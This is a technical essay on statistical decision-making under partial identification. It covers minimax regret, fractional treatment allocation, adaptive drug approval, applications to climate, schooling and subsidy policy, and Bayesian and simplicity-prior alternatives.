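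Philosophers often hold that a duty of equal treatment takes priority over good consequences, which would rule out splitting. Manski prefers to weigh the two and subtracts a fixed penalty from welfare whenever the planner splits. If L is −0.2 and H is 0.6, the largest regret is 0.2 without a split and 0.15 with one, so the planner stops splitting when the penalty exceeds 0.05. In the sentencing case the threshold is about 0.15. If Utah set a higher penalty than that, under minimax regret it would confine every offender rather than return to the judges' discretion, because the largest regret is 0.36 with universal confinement and 0.53 with discretion.

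If the law forbids different treatments within one year's cohort, the planner can still give one cohort the innovation and the next the status quo. This evens out the risk more slowly, and the inequality is then between people treated in different years.

Fractional allocations may also have political advantages. Manski points out that groups who cannot agree on a single treatment for everyone can compromise on the share of people who receive each one. They also have to agree only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities, as a Bayesian policy would require. Even agreeing on the possible states may be difficult, since the range depends on assumptions. People who believe that Utah's judges confined boys more or less at random would not accept an interval from 0.03 to 0.92.

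### More than two options

With three or more treatments, the argument from two crossing lines no longer works, and the best policy need not be a split. Manski gives an example in which a third treatment has the same mean outcome as the minimax-regret split in every state. For the range from −0.2 to 0.6, this could be a weaker version of the innovation that always has three-quarters of its effect, good or bad. Giving it to everyone limits regret to 0.15, the same as the split, but also treats everyone equally.

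In 2007, Jörg Stoye extended Manski's analysis to any finite number of treatments. For each treatment, the planner calculates the regret from a given set of shares if that treatment turns out as well as possible and the others as badly as possible. The minimax-regret shares make the largest of these regrets as small as possible. This method assumes that each treatment's mean outcome can lie anywhere in its own range, whatever the other means are.

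The results can be surprising. Suppose that the planner knows the mean outcome of the status quo, that treatment b could be anywhere from 0.2 worse to 0.6 better, and that treatment c could be anywhere from 0.1 worse to 0.1 better. The rule gives b to 70% of the population, c to 30% and the status quo to nobody. The largest regret is 0.21, and it occurs in two cases:

- If b is 0.6 better than the status quo and c is 0.1 worse, the 30% on c each lose 0.7.
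- If c is 0.1 better and b is 0.2 worse, the 70% on b each lose 0.3.

The status quo gets no share even though it would be the best treatment if b and c both proved harmful. In that case the planner's regret is at most 0.17. Keeping the earlier split, with 75% on b and 25% on the status quo, would risk a regret of 0.25. Adding c therefore changes the choice between b and the status quo, even though the planner has learned nothing new about either. This dependence on which treatments are available is a standard objection to minimax regret.

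A government setting climate policy also has many options, because it can cut emissions by any amount. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio apply minimax regret to this choice. They define a policy's regret under a given climate model as its total cost, from both emission cuts and warming, minus the total cost of the policy that would be best if that model were right. The planner cannot assign different policies to different parts of the planet, but can hedge by choosing an intermediate cut in emissions.

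An invented example shows how this differs from averaging the models. Let x be the fraction by which the world cuts its emissions. The cuts cost 50x², and warming causes damage of D(1 − x). Three climate models put D at 20, 30 and 80, for which the best cuts are 20%, 30% and 80%.

| Method | Chosen cut | Regret if D = 20 | Regret if D = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the three models | 43% | 2.7 | 6.7 |
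| Minimax regret | 50% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Maximin | 80% | 18 | 0 |

Maximin leads to the policy that is best under the most pessimistic model. Under minimax regret, the planner balances the risk of cutting too little against the risk of cutting too much. Only the two extreme models affect the choice, so ten more models with D near 30 would lower the average D but leave the minimax-regret cut at 50%. One more model with D at 95 would raise the cut to 57.5%. Ignoring the number of similar models is useful if that number depends mainly on how many research groups chose to build them. But relying on the extremes also means that one badly built model can shift the policy, so the planner has to decide which models are credible enough to include.

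Manski has since added uncertainty about the discount rate, which determines how much weight future generations get. One of his lectures on *Social Planning under Uncertainty* (2023) covered minimax-regret climate policy when both this rate and the climate models are uncertain.

### Successive cohorts

Manski (2007), in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice, With Application To Drug Approval*, extends the rule from a single decision to a planner who treats one cohort after another. Under his adaptive rule, the planner recalculates the range for each cohort from everything learned so far, then applies the one-off formula. The planner ignores the value of learning when setting the share, so no cohort bears a loss for the sake of later ones. The planner still learns, because a random split is a randomised experiment.

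Manski illustrates the rule with a life-threatening disease. Welfare is the average number of years patients survive during the four years after treatment. The planner knows that this average is 2.7 under the status quo but initially knows nothing about the innovation, so its average could be anything from 0 to 4. The rule therefore assigns (4 − 2.7) / 4, or 32.5%, of the first cohort to the innovation.

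A year later, the planner sees that 90% of the patients who received the innovation are still alive. If they all died in the following year, the average would be 0.9 years, and if they all survived to the end, it would be 3.6. In later years, 80%, 70% and 70% of the original group are alive.

| Year | Possible average under the innovation | Share given the innovation | Largest regret (years of life) |
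|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.6 | 33.3% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.3 | 37.5% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.1 | 57.1% | 0.17 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% | 0 |

The range shrinks by a third in the first year, but the share hardly changes because the possible gain and the possible loss shrink in almost the same proportion. By the fourth year, the planner knows that the innovation adds 0.4 years, so everyone receives it. The example assumes that cohorts are large enough to make sampling error negligible and that later patients respond like earlier ones.

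Manski wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve drugs on similar lines. The agency now either approves a drug for general sale or rejects it. Before the decision, only two or three thousand trial participants typically receive the drug, often less than 0.1% of the patients who might benefit. According to Manski, the agency can correct some mistaken approvals by monitoring patients, but mistaken rejections are often permanent because nobody collects further data on a rejected drug.

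Under partial approval, the FDA would allow limited sales while longer trials continued, and would raise the limit as evidence of benefit accumulated. Manski expects this to produce better evidence and reduce the harm from mistaken decisions. But the FDA cannot assign patients to treatments, so while it could limit the number of people using a drug, it could not choose them at random. Comparing the drug's users with everyone else would then raise the same identification problem as the medical records, so the reliable evidence would still have to come from the trials.

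Under the adaptive rule, an ambiguity need not be permanent. A planner could never learn from the 60/40 records which treatment was better, however many patients they covered. But a planner who gives the innovation to a random 58% of new patients and observes all their outcomes will learn the answer from the first large cohort, provided the contrast between the treatments is stable.

If some outcomes are never observed, the range for the contrast cannot shrink to a single value. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and are always missing for a fifth of the patients on each treatment. The range will then never be narrower than 0.4. If it still includes zero, the planner keeps splitting every cohort between the treatments.

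The same happens if the contrast changes from one cohort to the next with no stable pattern, as the urns did when a new administrator refilled them before each draw. Suppose the contrast is the sum of a stable part and a changing part. At first the planner knows only that the sum is between −1 and 1, and gives the innovation to half the population. The planner then learns from experience that the stable part is 0.2, but the changing part can still be anything from −0.4 to 0.4. The range is now −0.2 to 0.6 and the share stays at 75%, with a regret of up to 0.15 in every cohort. Even if the innovation outperformed the status quo by 0.5 in each of the last hundred cohorts, the planner would still keep a quarter of the next one on the status quo, unless the planner concluded from that record that the assumed range was wrong.

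## Choosing from a finite sample when the range stays wide

A planner who uses the share H / (H − L) must know L and H exactly, but a finite sample gives only estimates of them. More data would remove the sampling error but not narrow the range. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, work out what dominance, maximin and minimax regret imply for a planner who faces both problems.

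### A noisy estimate of the middle of the range

In this model, the data are one or more estimates with normally distributed errors of known size. Unlimited data would reveal the true values behind these estimates, called the reduced-form parameters, but not the welfare contrast, because two states can have the same reduced-form parameters and different contrasts.

The main example is a government deciding whether to adopt a policy that other countries have tried. It has an estimate of the policy's effect in each of those countries, and it assumes that the effects in any two countries differ by at most C per unit of difference in some background characteristic. Let μ be the true effect in the country most similar to the home country, Y its estimate, and σ the standard error of Y. If these two countries are x units apart, the effect at home can differ from μ by at most k = C · x. The contrast,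 which here is the effect at home, therefore lies between L = μ − k and H = μ + k. The government knows that this range is 2k wide, but it has only the noisy estimate Y of the midpoint μ.

The numbers come from an empirical example by the econometricians Ishihara and Kitagawa. C is 2.5 and the nearest country is 7.5 units away, so k, their product, is 18.75. The standard error is 3.9. If the estimate is 10, the estimated bounds on the effect at home are −8.75 and 28.75.

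A decision rule is now a plan that assigns a share to every estimate the government might see. In each state, the government averages the plan's regret over all possible samples, using the probabilities given by the normal distribution. It has no probabilities for the states, so it judges the plan by the state in which this average is highest.

### Dominance eliminates nothing

A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. When unlimited data would reveal the contrast, many rules are inadmissible. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that if the data are a single normal estimate of the contrast, only cutoff rules are admissible. These rules adopt the innovation for everyone when the estimate exceeds some fixed number and for no one otherwise.

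Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible under partial identification, assuming only that L is negative and H positive throughout some open set of reduced-form parameters. For contradiction, suppose that rule B dominates rule A, and take a value of μ in the set, such as 2. The contrast could have either sign there, and the data have the same distribution whichever sign it has. If B treated more people than A on average, it would do worse when the contrast was negative, and if it treated fewer, it would do worse when the contrast was positive. The two rules must therefore treat the same share on average when μ is 2, and likewise at every other value in the set. With normal errors, two different rules cannot have equal averages at all these values, a property that statisticians call completeness. A and B must then be the same rule, so B cannot dominate A.

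Even very strange rules pass this test. Suppose a government adopts the policy only if the estimate is below −30. If the true effect abroad is −40, the effect at home is at most −21.25, and the government will almost certainly adopt a harmful policy. Never adopting would avoid that loss, but it does not dominate the strange rule. If the effect is −5 abroad and 10 at home, the strange rule has a chance, though less than one in a billion, of adopting a beneficial policy. That tiny advantage in one state is enough to make the strange rule admissible, so the theorem is little evidence that such rules have merit.

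The same result applies to extending a local average treatment effect beyond the compliers. A planner who expands a programme to new people because the estimated effect on compliers is very negative also follows an admissible rule.

The theorem can fail if the errors are bounded. Suppose the estimate is never more than 1 away from μ, and k is 1. An estimate above 2 then proves the contrast is positive, and one below −2 proves it is negative. One possible rule treats everyone in the first case, no one in the second, and half the population otherwise. This rule dominates one that always treats half.

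### Why maximin ignores the data

Maximin often selects the rule of keeping the status quo whatever the data. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove this for cases where the status quo's lowest possible welfare is the same across all states as across only those in which the innovation is no better. In the latter states, no rule can beat the status quo, so no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's lowest welfare among them. Never adopting the innovation guarantees exactly that welfare across all states.

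The condition holds in the country example, where welfare under the status quo is zero in every state. If the estimate were 100, the estimated bounds would be 81.25 and 118.75, but a maximin government would still keep the status quo. It judges the whole plan before seeing the estimate, and any plan that sometimes adopts the policy has negative expected welfare in some state. A government that waited for the estimate, treated the estimated bounds as the true range and then applied maximin would adopt the policy. The extreme result therefore comes partly from maximin and partly from applying it to whole plans.

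The condition fails in the version of the 60/40 medical records in which the innovation has the higher guaranteed outcome. There, the status quo can reach its lowest value only when the innovation is better. If both options could instead be arbitrarily bad, every rule would have the same worst case, and maximin would typically give no basis for choosing among them.

### When minimax regret leads to a split

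Minimax regret does use the data. With a single estimate, the form of the optimal rule depends on how k compares with σ. Jörg Stoye found the dividing line in 2012:

k = √(π/2) · σ ≈ 1.25σ

If k is below this threshold, the planner should give everyone the innovation when the estimate is positive and no one when it is negative. If k is above it, the planner should instead split the population for some estimates.

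The threshold follows from a short calculation. Let p(μ) be the average share that a rule treats when the true effect abroad is μ. If μ is zero, the contrast could be k or −k, and the data would look the same. The regret is k(1 − p(0)) in the first case and k · p(0) in the second. These sum to k, so every rule has a maximum regret of at least k/2, and a rule that achieves k/2 must treat half the population on average when μ is zero.

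Such a rule must also have no higher regret at nearby values of μ. The contrast can be as large as μ + k, and the regret is then

(μ + k) · (1 − p(μ))

For this to peak at μ = 0, its slope there must be zero:

1/2 − k · p′(0) = 0, so p′(0) = 1 / (2k)

The average share must therefore rise by 1/(2k) per unit of μ when μ is near zero. The known-range formula has the same slope, since H / (H − L) equals (μ + k) / (2k) in this model.

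Under the yes-or-no rule, the average share is the probability of a positive estimate. Its slope at zero is 1 / (σ√(2π)), which equals 1/(2k) exactly at the threshold. When k is larger, the yes-or-no rule responds too sharply to the data. Its regret is highest when the effect abroad is small and has the opposite sign from the effect at home. In the calibrated example, if the effect is −4 abroad and 14.75 at home, the government rejects the policy in about 85% of samples, and its average regret is 12.5. A rule that responds more gradually can limit regret to k/2, or about 9.4.

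When k is below the threshold, the yes-or-no rule does not respond sharply enough to limit regret to k/2. But no other rule responds more sharply near zero, so the planner cannot improve on it by splitting and acts exactly as if k were zero.

### Many optimal rules

Above the threshold, many different rules have the right average and slope at zero and no higher regret elsewhere. Stoye's 2012 solution is a smooth curve. Writing Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the share is

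Φ(Y / s), where s = √(2k²/π − σ²)

Montiel Olea and colleagues add a piecewise-linear rule. It gives the innovation to no one if the estimate is below −ρ, to everyone if it is above ρ, and to a share (Y + ρ) / (2ρ) in between. The cutoff ρ is the positive solution of

ρ = k · (1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ))

The paper omits the minus sign inside Φ in one printing of this equation, and without it the equation has no positive solution. The form given here matches the paper's proof. Any weighted average of the smooth and piecewise-linear rules is also optimal, so there are infinitely many optimal rules.

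In the calibrated example, ρ is almost exactly 18.75 and s is about 14.4.

| Estimate | Estimated bounds | Share under the piecewise-linear rule | Share under the smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −18.75 to 18.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −8.75 to 28.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 1.25 to 38.75 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 11.25 to 48.75 | 1 | 0.98 |

The rules nearly agree at 10 but not at 20, where the smooth rule keeps 8% of the population on the status quo even though both estimated bounds are positive. Some caution is defensible, because the lower bound would be −3.75 if the true effect abroad were 15. But minimax regret alone provides no reason to prefer this caution to full adoption.

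A planner with several estimates can combine them into a weighted sum, or index. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove their general result for problems in which the contrast and the reduced-form parameters are linear functions of the state. The set of possible states must be convex and must include the mirror image of each state, with all effects reversed. They also assume that some optimal rule depends only on the best index and has its highest regret when the reduced-form parameters are zero. If the range at zero is wide enough relative to the sampling error, infinitely many rules are optimal. In that case, any optimal rule that depends only on this index, and never lowers the share as the index rises, must split the population for some data. If the upper bound also changes smoothly at zero, no yes-or-no cutoff on any weighted sum of the estimates is optimal.

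A planner could avoid explicit splitting by using irrelevant details of the data as a lottery, for example by adopting the policy whenever the estimate's sixth decimal is even. The regret of such a rule can be close to that of an optimal one, but the authors dismiss these rules as unnatural because a slightly higher estimate could reverse the decision.

The best index can also leave out useful data. In the calibrated example, a second country is almost as similar to home as the nearest one (its distance is 7.9), and its estimate is more precise (its standard error is 2.4). Neither optimal rule uses it. Suppose the government knew the effects exactly, and they were 10 in the nearest country and −10 in the second. Together they would place the effect at home between −8.75 and 9.75, and the known-range formula would give a share of 53%. The piecewise-linear rule would still give 77%. This is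 consistent with minimax regret because, in the worst case, both foreign effects are zero. The second country's effect then limits the effect at home only to between −19.75 and 19.75, a wider range than the nearest country implies.

### Selecting among the optimal rules

One way to choose among optimal rules is to pick the one that splits the population least often. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that the piecewise-linear rule splits over a narrower interval of estimates than any other optimal rule in a large class. This class includes rules that depend only on the best index, treat positive and negative estimates symmetrically, and respond less and less as the estimate moves away from zero.

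This is because the slope condition prevents the average share from rising too quickly near μ = 0, so the rule has to spread its response over a range of estimates. A straight line spreads it evenly. Any other shape in the class is steeper in the middle, so it would violate the condition if the interval were the same length or shorter.

This rule is meant for planners who put minimax regret first but find splitting costly or unfair. Under some conditions, it also remains optimal within a restricted class when the planner subtracts a fixed penalty for every split, as Manski does.

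The cutoff ρ is always smaller than k, so the planner may adopt the innovation for everyone even when the estimated bounds include zero. One application is to a researcher who fears that an unobserved factor has biased an estimate by up to k. In a conventional sensitivity analysis, the researcher calculates how large k must be before the true effect could be zero, and this value equals the estimate. With the piecewise-linear rule, the researcher can instead calculate how large k must be before the planner should hedge.

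| Estimate, in standard errors | Bias that could explain it away | Bias at which the planner starts to split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.01 |

The two answers are close when the estimate is large. But when the estimate is barely above zero, the planner would treat everyone even if the possible bias were 12 times the estimate.

Another way to choose between rules is to compare their profiled regret, which is the highest regret a rule can have at each value of a parameter that the data identify, such as the effect in the nearest country. Rules with the same overall maximum regret can have very different profiles. The figures for the calibrated example are as follows.

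| True effect in the nearest country | Piecewise-linear rule | Smooth rule | Yes-or-no rule | Always treat half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 12.5 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 19.4 |

The piecewise-linear rule has lower regret than the smooth rule at every value except zero, where they tie. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that this holds for a wide range of k and σ, though it can fail for small effects when k is just above the threshold. Always treating half is admissible in the ordinary sense, but the piecewise-linear rule dominates it once the planner compares profiles. Profiling therefore lets dominance exclude some rules that it could not otherwise exclude under partial identification. Montiel Olea and colleagues leave the choice of which parameter to profile to the researcher.

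The two optimal rules also behave differently as the sample grows. As σ approaches zero, ρ approaches k, so with a single estimate the piecewise-linear rule becomes the known-range formula, but the smooth rule does not. If the government knew that the effect abroad was exactly 20, the effect at home would have to lie between 1.25 and 38.75. The smooth rule would still keep 9% of the population on a status quo that was certainly worse. This rule remains minimax-regret optimal because the resulting regret, at most 3.5, is well below the maximum of 9.4.

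The authors caution that whether a rule should converge to the known-range formula depends on how one imagines the sample growing. But a planner who has learned everything the data can reveal, and knows which option is better, has no reason to choose the other for anyone, so the piecewise-linear rule is clearly preferable on this point. Minimax regret, applied to a complete plan, therefore does not by itself guarantee sensible choices once the data are in.

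### Squaring the regret

Oddly, the 1.25σ threshold means that a planner with better data may hedge more. Suppose k is 5 and the estimate is 2, so the estimated bounds are −3 and 7 whatever the standard error. If the standard error is 5, everyone receives the innovation because k is below the threshold, but if it is 1, k is far above the threshold and only 70% do.

This happens because the planner averages regret over samples. When the estimate is noisy, chance alone makes it positive in some samples and negative in others, so the noise randomizes the choice of treatment as a lottery would. Averaging counts this randomization in the planner's favor before the data are seen, but the planner sees only one sample and gives the whole population the same treatment. The same objection applies to a planner who tosses a coin to decide what everyone gets.

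Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, change the criterion by squaring regret before averaging it. Suppose one rule has a regret of 10 in half of all samples and zero in the rest, while another has a regret of 5 in every sample. Both have an average regret of 5, but the average square is 50 for the first and 25 for the second. The squared criterion therefore favours rules whose regret varies less from sample to sample. Kitagawa and colleagues connect it to the preferences of someone averse to regret.

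Under this criterion, the optimal share is always a fraction:

e^(2at) / (1 + e^(2at)), where t = Y/σ

The factor a depends only on k/σ. It is about 1.23 when k is zero and falls towards zero as k grows, which moves the share towards one half. In the example with k = 5 and an estimate of 2, the results are:

| Standard error | Share under minimax regret | Share under minimax squared regret |
|---|---|---|
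| 5 | 100% | 65% |
| 1 | 70% | 69% |

Squaring removes the sudden change from a split to full adoption. In the country example, the squared criterion gives shares of about 0.74 for an estimate of 10 and 0.89 for an estimate of 20.

The optimal share also has a Bayesian interpretation, in which an opponent, usually called Nature, picks the state to make the planner's problem as hard as possible. Under squared regret, Nature's best strategy is to choose between two opposite states with equal probability. In one, the effect abroad is aσ and the contrast is aσ + k, and in the other both signs are reversed. The planner's share equals the probability that the contrast is positive, given the estimate and Nature's strategy. Under ordinary regret with k above the threshold, Nature sets the effect abroad to zero, so the estimate contains no information about the sign of the contrast. Many rules do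 equally well against that strategy, since only their average share matters. Squared regret penalizes rules that let pure noise move the share, because the added variation does not lower average regret.

A drawback of the squared criterion is that it splits the population even when k is zero and a larger trial would settle which treatment is better. With no ambiguity and an estimate one standard error above zero, for example, 92% of the population would receive the innovation. A fractional share therefore no longer indicates that the planner faces ambiguity, because sampling error alone can produce it.

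### From one estimate to actual policies

Stoye (2012) analyzed the case of one estimate from an experiment of limited validity. Ishihara and Kitagawa then considered evidence from several studies, but searched for the best rule only among yes-or-no rules based on a weighted sum. According to Montiel Olea and colleagues, this restricted search can find the overall optimum when k is below the threshold but cannot when k is above it.

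Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, allows any number of estimates. The unknown state can even be an entire curve, such as the relation between a village's characteristics and the benefit of a new school. Yata takes a possible state and its mirror image, and supposes that the truth lies somewhere on the line between them. He solves this simpler problem for every such line and picks the hardest one, which has the highest minimax regret. At least one of the optimal rules for that line is also optimal for the full problem.

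Nature faces a trade-off in choosing the line, because states that produce a strong signal in the data can have larger contrasts, but the planner is also less likely to misjudge them. Yata measures the first effect with the modulus of continuity, the largest contrast possible when the reduced-form parameters have at most a given size, ε. With a single estimate, the modulus is ε + k. When k is above 1.25σ, the hardest line has ε = 0, so the data are uninformative and the planner must split. Below that threshold, the hardest line has a positive ε and the yes-or-no rule is optimal.

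Yata applies the method to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The government scored 293 villages and built schools in the 132 with the highest scores. Comparing villages just above and just below the cutoff gives a credible estimate of a school's effect there, but the effect further down the ranking is only partially identified. Yata asks whether the government should also build schools in the top fifth of the remaining villages. He assumes a limit on how quickly average enrolment can change with the score, and for every plausible limit, the expansion is not cost-effective under the minimax-regret rule.

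Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, examine a similar question about university subsidies in Colombia. Students qualified by meeting cutoffs on both ability and family wealth, so the cutoffs form a boundary instead of a single point. The decision is whether to raise the ability cutoff. The data identify the subsidy's effect on students at the boundary, but a higher cutoff would also exclude students beyond it.

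Qiu and Stoye value the subsidy's benefit at $59,744 for each additional student who attends college, and its cost at $12,234 per recipient. They estimate that raising the cutoff would lose about $6,350 per excluded student (standard error about $1,115) if those students responded like the ones at the boundary. They then let the effect on college attendance change by up to 0.5, 1 or 1.5 percentage points for each point of ability. The table gives the optimal probability of raising the cutoff.

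| Rise in the ability cutoff | Up to 0.5 points | Up to 1 point | Up to 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 38 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The recommendation is usually to leave the cutoff alone. The exceptions are large rises under weak assumptions, where the excluded students might have benefited much less than those at the boundary. For a rise of 38 under the weakest assumption, k is about $12,200, and raising the cutoff could gain nearly $5,900 per student or lose about $18,600.

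A probability of 0.24 could mean that the government holds one lottery to choose the cutoff for all the affected students, or that it applies the higher cutoff to a random 24% of them. Yata points out that the two are mathematically equivalent under minimax regret, although a single lottery could give them all the wrong cutoff.

Qiu and Stoye acknowledge several "leaps of faith". They treat the distribution of students as known and the estimate as exactly normal with a known standard error. They also describe their limits on how quickly the effect can change as ad hoc, although even the smallest exceeds their rough estimate from the data. These limits matter more than the sampling error here. With the same data, moving from the smallest limit to the largest changes the answer from 0 to 0.24.

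Nearly all these results assume exact normality. Normality is a good approximation for many estimates in large samples, but a rigorous justification would show that the rules themselves become optimal as the sample grows. Keisuke Hirano and Jack Porter developed such a theory in 2009 for problems in which the data identify the contrast. Their theory considers contrasts that shrink as the sample grows, so the choice stays difficult at any sample size.

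There are several competing extensions of that theory to partial identification. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, and Xu (2025), take the worst case over the unidentified part before averaging over samples. Kido averages over samples first. The order matters because sampling noise can act as a lottery only if the averaging comes first. Qiu and Stoye describe this literature as "still in flux", since different ways of imagining a large sample lead to different optimal rules.

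The rules are also hard to compute. Researchers have mostly guessed Nature's best strategy and then checked that neither Nature nor the planner could do better, which becomes impractical as problems grow. In 2025, Guggenberger and Huang approximated the solution by having the planner and Nature respond repeatedly to each other's past choices. The same year, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues developed an algorithm with a guaranteed limit on how far its answer is from the true minimum. It nearly reproduces the piecewise-linear rule in the one-estimate problem, but nobody has yet established how well either method works on much harder problems.

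## Probabilities for what the data cannot settle

A Bayesian planner assigns probabilities to every possible state, including those the data can never tell apart. If welfare is linear, the planner gives everyone the innovation when the expected contrast is positive and no one when it is negative.

The case for assigning these probabilities is strong because bounds treat a far-fetched state the same as a plausible one. In the 60/40 medical records, a Bayesian can give very little weight to the strange populations at the two ends of the range. In the Utah sentencing case, someone who has studied earlier attempts to reform boys by locking them up can put that knowledge into a prior. That knowledge would affect the bounds only if it ruled some values out completely. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes this use of prior information as the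 main advantage of the Bayesian approach.

Expected value also avoids two problems with minimax regret. Under expected value, the ranking of two treatments does not change when a third becomes available, and a Bayesian who picks the best plan before seeing the data will still want to follow it afterwards. A plan's expected welfare is the average, over all possible datasets, of the expected welfare of its action given each dataset, so a plan that picks the best action for each dataset is best overall.

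### The part of a prior that never changes

Let φ stand for the reduced-form parameters, which unlimited data would reveal, and Δ for the welfare contrast. Any prior over the two splits into a prior for φ and a conditional prior for Δ given φ:

p(φ, Δ) = p(φ) · p(Δ | φ)

The probability of the data Y depends only on φ, because states with the same φ produce the same data. Bayes' rule then gives

p(φ, Δ | Y) ∝ p(Y | φ) · p(φ) · p(Δ | φ) ∝ p(φ | Y) · p(Δ | φ)

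The data change the first factor, which concentrates on the true φ with enough data, but leave the second unchanged. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, concluded that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model, given a prior whose probabilities sum to one. But there is no "Bayesian free lunch", because the prior and posterior distributions are identical for some quantities.

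Beliefs about unobserved outcomes can still change as data arrive, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose an official in the bus survey assumes that willingness among the silent households is always ten points lower than among those that answer. If 60% of the answering households say yes, the official will conclude that 50% of the silent ones would, and that the overall share is 58%. The official's belief about the silent households changed only through the ten-point assumption, which no number of replies can test.

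Suppose that even with unlimited records, we could only narrow a contrast to between −0.2 and 0.6. An optimist considers every value in that range equally likely. A sceptic suspects that doctors gave the innovation to their healthiest patients, and so spreads 85% of the probability evenly over the values below zero and 15% evenly over those above it.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the innovation is better | 75% | 15% |
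| Expected contrast | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Recommendation | Treat everyone | Treat no one |

Both analysts have read the same records and agree about everything in them. Another million records would not change the table, since both already know φ. A randomised trial could end the disagreement by providing a different kind of data.

The sceptic's shortest 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the probability, runs from −0.2 to 0.4. It excludes a contrast of 0.5, although the records give no evidence against that value. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows the general result that, in large samples, Bayesian sets of the most probable values exclude part of the estimated identified set, while conventional confidence sets extend beyond its edges. A reader who treats a credible interval as a summary of the data will therefore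 overestimate how much can be learned from them.

The influence of the conditional prior varies from case to case. Macroeconomists often use models that trace how shocks, such as a cut in oil supply, spread through an economy, and they identify the effects only up to a set. According to *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026), much of the apparent information in some published results of this kind came from the conditional prior. But in the paper's own example, the effects of an oil supply shock hardly depend on that prior because the identified sets are narrow. A Bayesian can test for this dependence by changing the conditional prior and checking whether the answer changes.

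A Bayesian torn between the optimist and the sceptic might assign a probability to each. With equal weights the expected contrast is 0.08, so the planner treats everyone. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, points out that the data will never change these weights either. The optimist and the sceptic agree on the probability of every possible dataset, so no dataset can favour one over the other.

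### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

If data cannot determine which of two priors to use, perhaps a general principle can. The usual candidate is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. A simplicity prior expresses this advice as probabilities. In Solomonoff induction, the best-known version, each hypothesis is a computer program that generates the data, and its weight halves with every additional bit of length. Suppose a program in which doctors assigned treatments at random is ten bits shorter than one in which they favoured healthier patients, and both fit the records equally well. The odds are then 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of random assignment, and a planner who trusts them will treat everyone.

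The philosopher Richard Swinburne claims that "simplicity is evidence for truth". Manski knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, under any definition of simplicity. He argues that science everywhere finds complex wholes made of simple parts, and that understanding particles or cells is not enough to understand the galaxies or animals they form. He also asks what a preference for simplicity has to do with decisions. The economist Milton Friedman advised scientists to settle on one hypothesis, even though the choice among those that fit the evidence "must to some extent be arbitrary". Manski replies that Friedman never explained why they should settle on one at all, when they could report what each hypothesis predicts.

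The ten bits also depend on the language the programs are written in. In another language, the program with selective doctors might be shorter. This hardly matters for ordinary prediction, because accumulating evidence soon outweighs a fixed ten-bit advantage. Under permanent ambiguity, no evidence can offset that advantage, so the choice of language can determine the decision.

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the founders of infra-Bayesianism, objects on different grounds. A common justification for Solomonoff induction is that the universe is simple. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, so a simple universe could not contain an agent that uses it. It could contain an agent that uses a bounded version, which considers only programs the agent has time to run. Justifying that version requires the further assumption that the agent has the resources to compute the universe. Kosoy considers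 this assumption false, because an agent is a small part of its universe and could hardly simulate the whole. Her own approach assumes only that the universe has some simple properties that an agent can compute and exploit.

The best defense of simplicity is that nobody can do without it. Manski's bounds depend on the assumption that future patients will respond as the recorded ones did. The records fit equally well with the hypothesis that the innovation works until some future date and then becomes poisonous. Manski discusses a similar puzzle of Nelson Goodman's, about whether green objects might turn blue, and suggests that a scientist could reasonably dismiss the possibility by assuming that physical properties are stable. A defender of Occam's razor will say that this assumption is itself a preference for simplicity. Without some such preference, the identified set for any future outcome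 would contain every possible value.

Tom Sterkenburg offers another defence of the razor in a 2025 paper that Manski quotes. He uses statistical learning theory to justify it as a means to an end, without assuming that the truth is simple. Learners who choose from a restricted class of hypotheses are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern, so their success on past data is a better guide to their success on new data of the same kind. This is a good answer to Manski's demand for a foundation, but it concerns errors that further data would expose. The random-doctor and selective-doctor hypotheses predict the same records, so more records would not show which is wrong.

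These replies justify using simplicity to decide which hypotheses belong in S, but they give much weaker support for odds of 1,024 to 1 between two hypotheses that are both credible enough to be included. The idea that doctors favour healthier patients is hardly contrived, and a planner who dismissed it because it takes ten more bits to write down would be making a medical judgement on non-medical grounds.

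### One prior for what can be learned, many for the rest

Robust Bayesian methods use a set of priors instead of one. The set cannot include every prior, because a planner who starts with all possible priors and updates each one usually ends with all possible priors, and so learns nothing (Lim and Park 2026, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*).

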